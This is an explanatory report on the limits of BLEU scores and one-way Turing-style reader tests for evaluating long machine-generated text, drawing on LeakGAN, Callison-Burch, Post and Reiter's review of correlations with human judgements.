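# Can BLEU Scores and Human Turing-Style Tests Measure the Quality of Long Generated Text?

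## Why BLEU and Turing-style tests were applied to long generated text

To judge how well their systems write, many developers of text generators have relied on two measures for about a decade. BLEU automatically scores a generated text by how many short runs of words it shares with text that people wrote. In a Turing-style test, readers guess whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, and the result is usually the share of guesses that were "human". Researchers have used both to evaluate open-ended generation, such as writing stories, essays or news, where many very different outputs would be equally acceptable.

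BLEU was developed for machine translation, where output can be compared with a human translation of the same sentence, and overlap between the two is a plausible sign of quality. An invented news story has no such reference text. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore used their whole test set as the reference, so a generated poem scored well if its word pairs appeared anywhere in a collection of real poems. They also mixed 20 real Chinese poems with 40 machine-made ones and asked 70 experts to tell them apart. As Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) later pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short*, there was no agreed measure for this kind of text at the time, and many papers adopted the same methods. Some had doubts about them. Che, Li and colleagues (2017), for example, reported BLEU for their poems in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial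 Networks* but warned that it might not be a proper metric.

### The LeakGAN evaluation

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, applied this approach to text they called long. Their system, LeakGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator writes sentences and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to fool the discriminator. In earlier text GANs such as SeqGAN and RankGAN, the generator received only one score at the end of each sentence, which gave it little to learn from when the sentence was long. LeakGAN's generator also receives the discriminator's internal features at every word.

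Guo and colleagues counted text as long if it had more than 20 words. From a set of news sentences, they removed words that occurred fewer than 4,050 times, along with the sentences containing them. They also removed sentences shorter than 20 words. This left a vocabulary of 5,742 words. They trained on 200,000 sentences and held back 10,000 for testing. The table gives their results on a scale from 0 to 1. The number after "BLEU" is the length of the longest run of words that the score counts.

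| News sentences | SeqGAN | RankGAN | LeakGAN | Real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.859 | 0.778 | 0.956 | not reported |
| BLEU-3 | 0.602 | 0.478 | 0.819 | not reported |
| BLEU-4 | 0.454 | 0.411 | 0.627 | not reported |
| BLEU-5 | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.498 | not reported |
| Share of guesses "real" | 0.236 | not tested | 0.554 | 0.651 |

LeakGAN leads on every row, and its BLEU advantage grew with sentence length, which Guo and colleagues took as support for their claim about long text. The column for genuine news sentences has no BLEU score, so a reader cannot know whether 0.956 is close to human writing or above it. RankGAN's BLEU-5 score also looks odd because it is higher than the model's BLEU-4 score. Any matching run of five words contains two matching runs of four, so BLEU-5 should normally be lower.

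Guo and colleagues added an online questionnaire because, as they acknowledged, BLEU covers only local statistics. They drew 20 sentences at random from each of three sources (SeqGAN, LeakGAN and real news) and recruited 62 people to judge 30 sentences each. Each sentence therefore got 31 judgements and scored one point whenever someone took it for real. LeakGAN averaged 0.554 points per judgement, more than double SeqGAN's average and about 0.1 below that of the real sentences. On these figures, a reader shown equal numbers of LeakGAN and real sentences would have guessed right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

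Guo and colleagues found that chance in the guessing would produce a difference this large between LeakGAN and SeqGAN less than one time in a million. But the 1,860 guesses covered only 20 sentences per source, and the significance test did not compare LeakGAN with the real news.

In one LeakGAN sample in the paper, the American Medical Association announces that militants "had been arrested in connection with the murder of the same incident". Each phrase is ordinary news English, but an incident can't be murdered and a doctors' association doesn't announce arrests. The questionnaire items, printed in the appendix to the paper's 2017 preprint, include one that begins "The couple's lives are still missing and they have been killed". Some of the real sentences are also odd outside their articles. In one, a speaker complains of poor pay for having "to pick up a dead off of the ground". Readers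 rejected about a third of the genuine items.

Guo and colleagues concluded from the guesses that LeakGAN's sentences have "higher global consistency and better readability" than SeqGAN's, but they had asked people only whether a sentence was real.

The gap between these results and the conclusions researchers draw from them raises three questions, which the rest of this report examines. Did either number measure quality? Would 62 other people, or 20 other sentences, have produced the same result? Would a score from single sentences also hold for a page, where each paragraph has to follow from the last, or for a book?

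### Sampling, temperature and diversity

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. No step drafts or checks the text as a whole, which helps explain why a score can rise while the writing stays senseless.

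The person running the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If the model's raw score for candidate *i* is z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely word's probability approaches 100%.

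Caccia and colleagues showed the effect on an ordinary language model trained on the same news collection that Guo and colleagues had used. At temperature 2.0, the model's sentences were ungrammatical. At 1.0 they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they read well and still varied. At 0.0 the model repeated one sentence about a company's share price.

That last case shows the difference between quality, which is how good each output is, and diversity, which is how much of the range of human writing a system can produce. Caccia and colleagues observed that a system that repeats one flawless sentence would get a perfect BLEU score under the SeqGAN procedure, despite having no diversity. Changing the temperature can improve quality at the expense of diversity, or the reverse. Guo and colleagues used a higher temperature to train LeakGAN and a lower one to generate its samples,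 so both of their measures partly reflect those settings. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), a team that overlapped with Guo's, soon reported in *Texygen* that LeakGAN's sentences resembled one another more than those of most rival systems.

Someone who reads a single text also can't detect a lack of diversity. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and sampled 100 continuations at temperature 1. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman sends the man to the second street on the left, and in 18 to the second on the right. A bakery is mentioned in 16. Each of these endings is competent, so a reader in a Turing-style test who saw only one would have no reason to object.

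### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long distinguished between a measure's validity and its reliability. A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Systematic error reduces validity, and random error reduces reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to model judges, which are language models that rate text, but it fits any score.

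BLEU is repeatable in a narrow sense, since the same text and references always yield the same score, but that is no evidence that the score measures quality. Results may not repeat when the experimental set-up changes. On a collection of image captions, Guo and colleagues reported a BLEU-2 of 0.950 for LeakGAN and 0.831 for SeqGAN. Zhu and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, tested both systems on captions from the same collection, but trained them on 10,000 captions instead of 80,000, and got 0.746 and 0.745. LeakGAN's lead on longer word runs, measured by BLEU-5, also shrank, from 0.686 against 0.427 in the original paper to 0.230 against 0.180. The experiments used different amounts of training data and different reference captions, so neither result is wrong. But a claim that one system writes better than another should hold under such changes.

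Validity is harder to establish because there is no direct measure of quality to check against. Researchers usually show instead that a new measure correlates with one that people already trust, which measurement theorists call convergent validity. For generated text, the trusted measure is nearly always human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the ratings may themselves be unsound, since researchers define "fluency" or "coherence" in different ways, if they define them at all, and raters often understand the words differently again. If the ratings are unsound, a correlation with them shows very little.

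### Turing's game and the one-way reading test

The questionnaire in the LeakGAN paper is headed "Turing Test" but has little in common with the original. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

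Turing designed the imitation game to test thinking, and the quality of the writing hardly matters in it. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is off by 100. These replies help a machine pass as human, but they would not count as good work outside the game.

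In a one-way reading test, the reader gets a finished text and cannot ask questions, probe a contradiction or see how long an answer takes. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) roughly measured the effect of this in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They gave 500 transcripts of live Turing tests to 109 students to read. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while the students were right 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. The interrogators had come from social media and the students from a university participant pool, so the loss of questioning may not account for the whole difference.

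Machines have since passed the live version as well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. The test used short conversations, so it doesn't show whether the same model could write a good chapter.

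One-way tests remain the popular form. The headline finding of dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), an August news agency report on research from Cambridge University Press, is that readers could not identify the AI-generated stories. In December, the US broadcaster Marketplace covered the same subject in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

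### From twenty words to a novel

Guo and colleagues called their 20-word news sentences long in comparison with image captions of about 10 words and Chinese poems of 20 characters, but they named news articles and product descriptions as the practical goal. By 2019, readers in one experiment were guessing the authorship of excerpts of up to 192 tokens, about a paragraph. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) uses 600 recently published novels, none of them machine-written, which average 121,000 tokens and run up to 397,000. Stories in the other evaluation collections it uses for comparison average between 79 and 2,500 tokens. Machine-written fiction has reached a scale similar to that of the novels, with stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026).

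Texts described as "long" have grown several thousandfold since LeakGAN, which makes both automatic and human evaluation harder. A text of 20 words has hardly any room for a plot that contradicts itself or an argument that reaches no conclusion, so a measure that ignores such faults misses little in a sentence but may miss nearly everything that matters in a book. Human evaluation also takes far longer. A novel of 121,000 tokens is roughly 90,000 words, or six hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Repeating the LeakGAN questionnaire with 60 novels and 31 readers for each would take about 11,000 hours.

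Few researchers can pay for that, which affects how they evaluate long text. According to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate long generated text, the share of papers that study long-form generation rose from around 30% to 50% in 2025, while the share of all papers with any human evaluation stayed at about 20%. Half of the papers the reviewers examined by hand used models as judges.

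## What BLEU measures and what it cannot see

Human evaluation took too much time for routine use even when the texts were short. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that judging summaries by hand at the scale of one 2003 evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours, even with only a few simple questions. Translation researchers had the same problem, because a team that adjusts its system every day can't ask people to reread thousands of sentences each time. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a fast substitute. Teams use it to compare the performance of different systems, or versions of one system, over many sentences.

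Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU was designed for large documents with several reference translations, but researchers very often apply it to single sentences with one reference.

### How the calculation works

The software first splits the texts into tokens, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks. It then checks whether each n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) in the generated text also occurs in a reference text. The share of n-grams that do is the precision for that n. BLEU normally uses runs of one to four tokens.

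If every matching word counted, a system could get perfect single-word precision by writing "the" eight times. BLEU therefore clips the count, so an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, only two of the eight copies count, and the precision is 2/8.

The software adds up matches and totals over the whole test set before dividing:

p_n = (clipped n-gram matches in all sentences) / (n-grams in all generated sentences).

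BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero. This rarely happens over thousands of sentences but is common for a single sentence, so some versions of BLEU replace zero counts with a small number, which is called smoothing.

Precision alone favours short output, since a system that writes only the words it is sure of makes few mistakes. The obvious remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning how much of the reference the output covers. But recall is hard to define when there are several references, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). Nobody wants a translation that contains the wording of all four. BLEU has a brevity penalty instead:

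BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

Here c is the total length of the output and r is the total length of the references, counting for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output. The full formula is

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

### A reversed meaning and a faithful paraphrase

Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on friday after the vote". The table shows how three other sentences score against it.

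| Generated sentence | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister resigned on friday before the vote | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| minister resigned on friday | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.37 |
| once the ballot ended the minister stepped down that friday | 4/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

The sentence with the highest score reverses the order of events. The headline in the second row is true but incomplete, and its score comes entirely from the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/4). The last sentence has the same meaning as the reference but shares no run of three words with it, so it scores zero. A common smoothing method would raise its score to about 0.10.

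BLEU also gives every word the same weight. Changing "after" to "before" lowers the score as much as changing it to "banana", and leaving out "not" lowers it no more than leaving out "the" in the same position.

In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues found a real case of a good translation and a garbled one with nearly the same number of matching n-grams. According to the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. The good translation had "will not attend" for the boycott, and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The garbled one left out that he would stay away. The good translation matched 24 single words, 19 pairs, 15 triples and 12 runs of four, and the garbled one matched 27, 20, 15 and 10.

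ROUGE, an overlap score that Lin designed for summaries, divides the number of n-grams a text shares with the references by the number in the references, so it measures recall, while BLEU measures precision. One version, ROUGE-L, instead finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

Lin gave an example of why the second version, ROUGE-L, is useful. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE score for word pairs, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But it does no better than BLEU on the sentences about the minister's resignation. The reversed sentence keeps seven of the eight reference words in order and gets 0.88, while the paraphrase keeps three and gets 0.33.

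### Reordering a text without changing its score

BLEU checks word order only within runs of up to four words, and the order of the runs does not affect the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated how many ways a text can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score.

Take a generated text of k words. It contains k − 1 pairs of neighbouring words, and b of these pairs match the reference. At each of the other k − 1 − b pairs, someone could cut the text without losing a match, because any matching run of three or four words is made of matching pairs and so never crosses a cut. The cuts leave k − b blocks, which can go in any order. That gives

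(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 2 × 1

arrangements, all of which score at least as well as the original.

Their example is an 18-token translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, in which 10 pairs of adjacent tokens match a reference translation. Splitting it wherever a pair doesn't match gives eight blocks, which can be put in 8!, or 40,320, orders without lowering the BLEU score. One order begins "which will he was, when taken" and gets the same score as the original. In the 2005 evaluation, some translations from the system with the second-best BLEU score had more than 10^73 such orders.

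The formula slightly overcounts when two blocks are identical. Otherwise it is a lower bound, since it counts only rearrangements of the existing words. Someone could also replace any unmatched word with any other. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that "when" and "taken" in the Miami sentence could become "black" and "helicopters" without affecting the score.

The number of arrangements grows very quickly with length. A 100-word text with 60 matching pairs has 40 blocks and about 40! (8 × 10^47) arrangements. At the same rate of matching, a 500-word text has 200 blocks and roughly 10^375 arrangements, almost all of which are nonsense.

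The argument is weaker when a text is close to its reference. If every pair of adjacent words matches, the text is a single block with only one possible order, and Callison-Burch and colleagues accept that the problem shrinks as translations improve. A good translation can approach its reference because both render the same source sentence. An original story shares no source text with the reference story, so even an excellent one will consist mostly of unmatched pairs.

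### How length and open-endedness weaken the score

A 400-word court report could copy its reference exactly, except for changing the verdict from "guilty" to "innocent". The changed word would break one single-word match, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, and BLEU would fall from 1 to 0.994. In the eight-word sentence about the minister, one wrong word lowered the score by 0.41. A single error lowers BLEU less in a longer text, even if it reverses the text's main point.

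Structure also has little effect on BLEU. Randomly shuffling the 20 sentences of a 400-word story can break only the n-grams that cross from one sentence into the next, which are 19 of the 399 pairs, 38 of the 398 triples and 57 of the 397 runs of four. The shuffled story still scores at least about 0.93 against the original. An equally good story in different words would score far lower.

Clipping also becomes less effective in longer texts. "The" can match only twice against the sentence about the minister, but 1,000 words of English prose contain it about 60 times, along with many copies of "of the" and "in the". Two long texts on unrelated subjects will therefore share many single words and a fair number of word pairs, whatever their quality. They will share very few four-word sequences, mostly stock phrases such as "for the first time". Because BLEU multiplies the four precisions, these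 few phrases can largely determine which of two long texts scores higher.

BLEU does not measure faults that develop over pages, because it never compares one part of a text with another. According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), researchers who want to know whether a story is coherent may ask people whether the same characters appear throughout and whether the actions make sense given the plot so far. To answer, people have to compare passages that may be hundreds of words apart. If a character dies in one chapter and gives a speech in a later one, both passages can still consist of ordinary four-word sequences. Clipping lowers the score of a text that repeats the same words far more often than the reference does, but it has no effect when a scene occurs twice in different wording.

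A large translation test consists of thousands of short comparisons, each between a machine-translated sentence and a human translation of it. A generated story of the same length has no human version of each sentence, so BLEU can only compare the whole story with some other whole text.

In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of automatic scores. They concluded that overlap scores suit short, fact-based texts but are less useful for complex texts with varied wording, and noted that a paraphrase may score low even when its meaning is identical.

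### Using a whole test set as the reference

Many researchers who generate free-standing sentences follow the SeqGAN procedure, with a whole test set as the reference. According to *Distributional Discrepancy* (2020), such a reference usually holds hundreds of thousands of real sentences. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) gives the formula:

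corpus-BLEU(S_gen, S_ref) = (1 / |S_gen|) × Σ BLEU(W, S_ref), summed over every sentence W in S_gen.

S_gen is the set of generated sentences and S_ref the set of real ones, with 10,000 in each for that paper's experiments. The formula scores each sentence separately and averages the results, without the pooling in the original BLEU. The brevity penalty also has almost no effect, because the 10,000 real sentences nearly always include one about as long as the generated sentence. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) omits the penalty.

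The bigger change is that the reference no longer has the meaning the sentence is supposed to express. In translation, "before the vote" counts as a match only if a human translator used those words for the same source sentence, but here it counts if it appears in any of 10,000 sentences on any subject. Because the score mainly rewards familiar phrases, a sentence can take its first four words from a football report and the next four from an election story and lose only the n-grams that span the two parts.

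*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) adds that the procedure penalises grammatical sentences for containing new n-grams, which makes little sense when the task is to write original text. The score also ignores diversity, as the example of the single repeated sentence showed.

De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) showed in *Training language GANs from Scratch* that nonsense can score almost as well on BLEU as real text. They trained a 5-gram model on the news collection that Guo and colleagues had used for LeakGAN. A 5-gram model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, picks each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text, with an adjustment for rare word sequences, and ignores everything earlier in the sentence. One of its sentences ends "they'll be best remembered as scheduled by accident and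 emergency units". The model's sentences got a BLEU-5 of 20.67 out of 100, compared with 20.73 for real sentences from the training data.

The model scores well because BLEU-5 checks runs of up to five words, and the model has learned which five-word runs are common. Any system that is good at producing common short runs will score close to real text, whether or not its sentences make sense.

The experiment also gives a BLEU score for real news, which the LeakGAN paper lacked. That score is about 0.21, less than half the 0.498 that Guo and colleagues reported for LeakGAN. The two teams may have used different settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a score well above that of human writing would be a reason to suspect that a system relies on stock phrases.

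BLEU scores and rankings also depend on the choice of reference sentences. Zhu and colleagues scored the same systems against their training captions and against held-out captions. SeqGAN's BLEU-2 was 0.917 on the first and 0.745 on the second. TextGAN had the highest BLEU-5 of the six systems against the training captions, at 0.523, but came second against the held-out ones, with 0.207 to LeakGAN's 0.230. It had the lowest BLEU-2 in both comparisons, so it could rank first or last depending on which BLEU score was used.

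### How settings change the score

Even with a fixed text and a fixed reference, the score depends on how the software splits them into tokens. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output for 12 language pairs under several common schemes. The scores for each pair varied by 0.5 to 1.8 points out of 100, and by about 1.0 on average. Post noted that many papers announce improvements smaller than that. The German-to-English output scored 31.2 with one widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the official script of the field's main annual competition. Ignoring capital letters raised the second score to 34.2.

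The number of references has an even larger effect. For English to Finnish, the same output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two, because a second reference gives each n-gram another chance to match. Post also tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, but he couldn't tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models.

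Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the references itself, so that users can't alter them, and applies its own tokenisation to both texts. It also prints a short string that records the settings, so scores with identical strings are comparable. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors often left the string out, and that some still copied scores from other papers without knowing how the text had been tokenised.

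Standard software can also give misleading scores on unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) contains an example with glosses (written labels for signs) such as "HAMBURG1*". SacreBLEU's default setting splits off the asterisk as a separate token, so every asterisk in the output can match one in the reference. The same pair of texts scored 25.61 with this setting and 10.18 without it.

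SacreBLEU made BLEU more reliable for translation by letting two teams with the same output get the same score. But it was built to download references for translation tests, so researchers who score free generation still choose their own references, sample sizes and settings.

### Whether errors average out

Defenders of BLEU can reply that it should not be used to judge single sentences. Over thousands of sentences, lucky matches and unlucky paraphrases should affect similar systems about equally, so a difference between their overall scores can still reflect a difference in quality. Pooling sentences also helps with zero scores. If the reversed sentence and the paraphrase about the minister were the whole test set, their combined score would be 0.30, even though the paraphrase alone scores zero. Papineni and colleagues supported the argument with evidence that BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English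 systems correlated with human judgements.

More references also help. Suppose a second translator had written "once the vote ended the minister stepped down on friday". The paraphrase would then match eight of its ten words, five of nine pairs, three of eight triples and two of seven four-word sequences, and its score would rise from 0 to 0.47. The reversed sentence would still score higher, at 0.59, but the gap between them would be much smaller.

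These are good arguments for BLEU's original purpose. Their first limit is that averaging cancels only random errors. If a system habitually words things differently from the human translators, it loses points repeatedly, and a larger test set only makes the measurement of that penalty more precise. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore approved of BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system, tuning its settings and comparing systems built in similar ways, but advised against using it to compare systems that work very differently.

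Averaging also can't recover information that the individual scores lack. If changing the verdict lowers a court report's score by 0.006, changing it in 1,000 such reports lowers the average by 0.006 too. Callison-Burch and colleagues similarly warned against using BLEU to detect improvements in aspects of translation that it doesn't model well. In long text, one thing it doesn't model well is whether the parts agree with each other.

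Adding references stops helping when the task doesn't determine the content. Each new translation of a sentence covers more ways to say the same thing, but a second story written from the same prompt may differ in its characters, events and ending, so it does little to show whether a third story is good. Adding thousands of references does raise the scores, but the text is then being compared with a whole test set, and a 5-gram model can score nearly as high as real news.

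## How closely BLEU follows human judgements of quality

The weaknesses in BLEU's formula would matter less if its scores still agreed with readers' opinions in practice. To find out, researchers compute the metric for a set of machine-written texts, ask people to rate the same texts, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. The most common measure is Pearson's r:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

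Here x_i is the metric's score for item i, y_i is the human rating of that item, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the items.

Researchers can correlate BLEU with human ratings across whole systems or across single texts. For a system-level correlation, they compare each system's average human rating with its overall BLEU score, so ten systems give ten points. For a text-level correlation, every output is a separate point. System-level correlations are usually higher because averaging removes much of the random error. They help a developer choose between systems, but only a text-level correlation can show whether a high score for one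 story means that the story is good.

A rough conversion makes the numbers easier to interpret. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the probability that the metric puts two randomly chosen items in the same order as people do is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If BLEU had a correlation of 0.3 with human judgements, it would rank two items in the same order as human judges 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That rises to 75% at a correlation of 0.7 and 82% at 0.85.

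### What a correlation can hide

If four systems have average human ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73 out of 100, and BLEU scores of 31, 30, 30 and 31, the correlation is zero and BLEU doesn't help in choosing among them. Adding a very poor system, with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15, raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU still can't separate the four good systems.

A narrow range of quality lowers the correlation, even if the metric works as well as before, because the real differences between items are small compared with the random error. A correlation therefore applies only to systems that vary in quality about as much as those in the study.

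The human ratings can also be at fault. If raters disagree with one another, no metric can match them closely. Raters may also agree for the wrong reasons. Reiter and Belz (2009) point out in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* that in most translation studies the raters knew only the target language and compared each output with a single reference translation, often one sentence at a time. That task is close to what BLEU does, and Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU agreed better with such raters than with bilingual ones.

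Even careful ratings may not predict whether a text is useful. Reiter and Belz cite an experiment on data from newborn intensive care, in which participants preferred charts to written summaries but were more likely to make the correct decision from the summaries.

### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected the evidence through a structured review, a method from clinical medicine in which the reviewer fixes the search terms and selection criteria in advance so that the choice of papers does not depend on personal knowledge. In June 2017, he searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, and added the yearly reports on metrics from WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. He kept studies that correlated standard BLEU with human evaluations of at least five systems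 or five texts, which left 34 papers with 284 correlations.

Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint, something researchers in drug trials measure in place of the outcome they care about, such as the amount of HIV in the blood instead of survival. He classed a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low, using thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute essentially disregards surrogate endpoints with low correlations.

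Most correlations between BLEU and human judgements were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems, but poor when they compared single translations. For natural language generation, in which systems typically write from data, correlations were poor for both whole systems and single texts. The review also found six correlations for other kinds of system, of which five were low and one, from a study of summaries, was high.

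Even for translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied from year to year. The table gives the system-level correlations at WMT for news translation between German and English, using Spearman's ρ up to 2013 and Pearson's r after that.

| Direction | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
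| English to German | 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Only six of the 20 values reach the medium threshold, and all six are from 2013 or later. The languages, the subject matter and the general type of human evaluation stayed the same. Reiter took this variation as a sign that the correlation depends on details such as which systems take part and which texts they translate. If so, it is hard to predict whether BLEU will work in a new setting.

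Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the studies measured effects on real users.

Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU diagnostically in translation, to help developers discard bad ideas quickly. It does not support using BLEU for other kinds of system, for single texts, or as a paper's main evidence that one method is better than another. He also worried that BLEU might be unfair to newer technologies such as neural networks, but he could not settle this from the papers he surveyed. His search by title will have missed some studies, but he read several that it missed or that came out later, and they agreed with his main findings.

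### Translation systems and outliers

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) adds to the evidence for using BLEU to compare translation systems. People rated seven samples of English translations from Dinka, Eritrean Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi without knowing which of two systems had produced them, and BLEU correlated with their ratings at 0.94. The researchers estimated that the lowest BLEU score at which a translation is still usable is about 23.5 out of 100.

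That is a reasonable use of BLEU, but seven data points are very few, and the researchers chose the languages so that the samples would range widely in quality. The correlation shows that BLEU can separate poor translations from good ones, but it gives little evidence about whether BLEU can tell which of two good systems is better.

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined this problem in the methods researchers use to judge translation metrics. They found that the results depend heavily on which translations researchers include. Outliers have the largest effect and often lead to false confidence in a metric, as with the fifth system above.

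They proposed comparing pairs of systems instead, which is closer to how authors use BLEU when they claim to have beaten an earlier system. Suppose a team accepts a new system only if it gains at least two BLEU points. The team may accept a system that human raters find no better than the old one, or reject one that they find significantly better. With human ratings for many pairs, researchers can count both kinds of mistake at any threshold. A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections. The choice of threshold matters because, as Post noted, many papers announce improvements of less than one point.

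The organisers of WMT25 planned to base its official ranking on human evaluation, which they called more reliable than their automatic ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released the automatic ranking to help participants write their papers, and warned that it may favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality score to choose among them.

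BLEU also has stronger alternatives for translation than it did in 2018. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) advise translation researchers to use COMET or MetricX, neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, as the main automatic measure. They suggest keeping BLEU only for comparison with older papers, citing Mathur and colleagues and WMT's 2025 results for automatic metrics.

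### Weather forecasts, restaurant listings and chat

Reiter and Belz tested BLEU on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. A typical forecast is about a dozen words long, for example "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening". In their second experiment, 14 experienced forecast readers rated texts from six computer systems and from professional forecasters, scoring clarity and accuracy separately on a scale of 1 to 7. Three meteorologists wrote reference texts from the same weather data.

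Across these seven sources, BLEU correlated at 0.58 with ratings of clarity and −0.28 with ratings of accuracy. SumTime, a system that uses hand-written rules, had the best average rating for both, but BLEU ranked it fifth. When Reiter and Belz kept only the five sources that reported the same content in different words, the correlation with clarity rose to 0.86.

BLEU was a fair guide to wording when the content was fixed, but a poor one when systems also had to decide what to report. This matters for open-ended generation, because the writer of a story or an essay decides nearly all of the content. Readers also seem to care more about content than wording. In an earlier SumTime study, when readers found one forecast clearer and another more accurate, they judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of cases and the clearer one in 18%.

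An earlier experiment by Reiter and Belz shows how the choice of references can distort the result. Meteorologists produced the reference texts by editing professional forecasts. The unedited forecasts then scored 0.95 on BLEU, far above every computer system, but expert readers ranked them third of six.

The two experiments were small, and Reiter and Belz acknowledged that none of their correlations would pass a strict significance test. They expected the findings to carry over to other short, simple texts with little variety. They urged particular caution with longer and more complex texts, because the metrics did not measure qualities such as coherence and Reiter and Belz knew of no validation studies on such texts.

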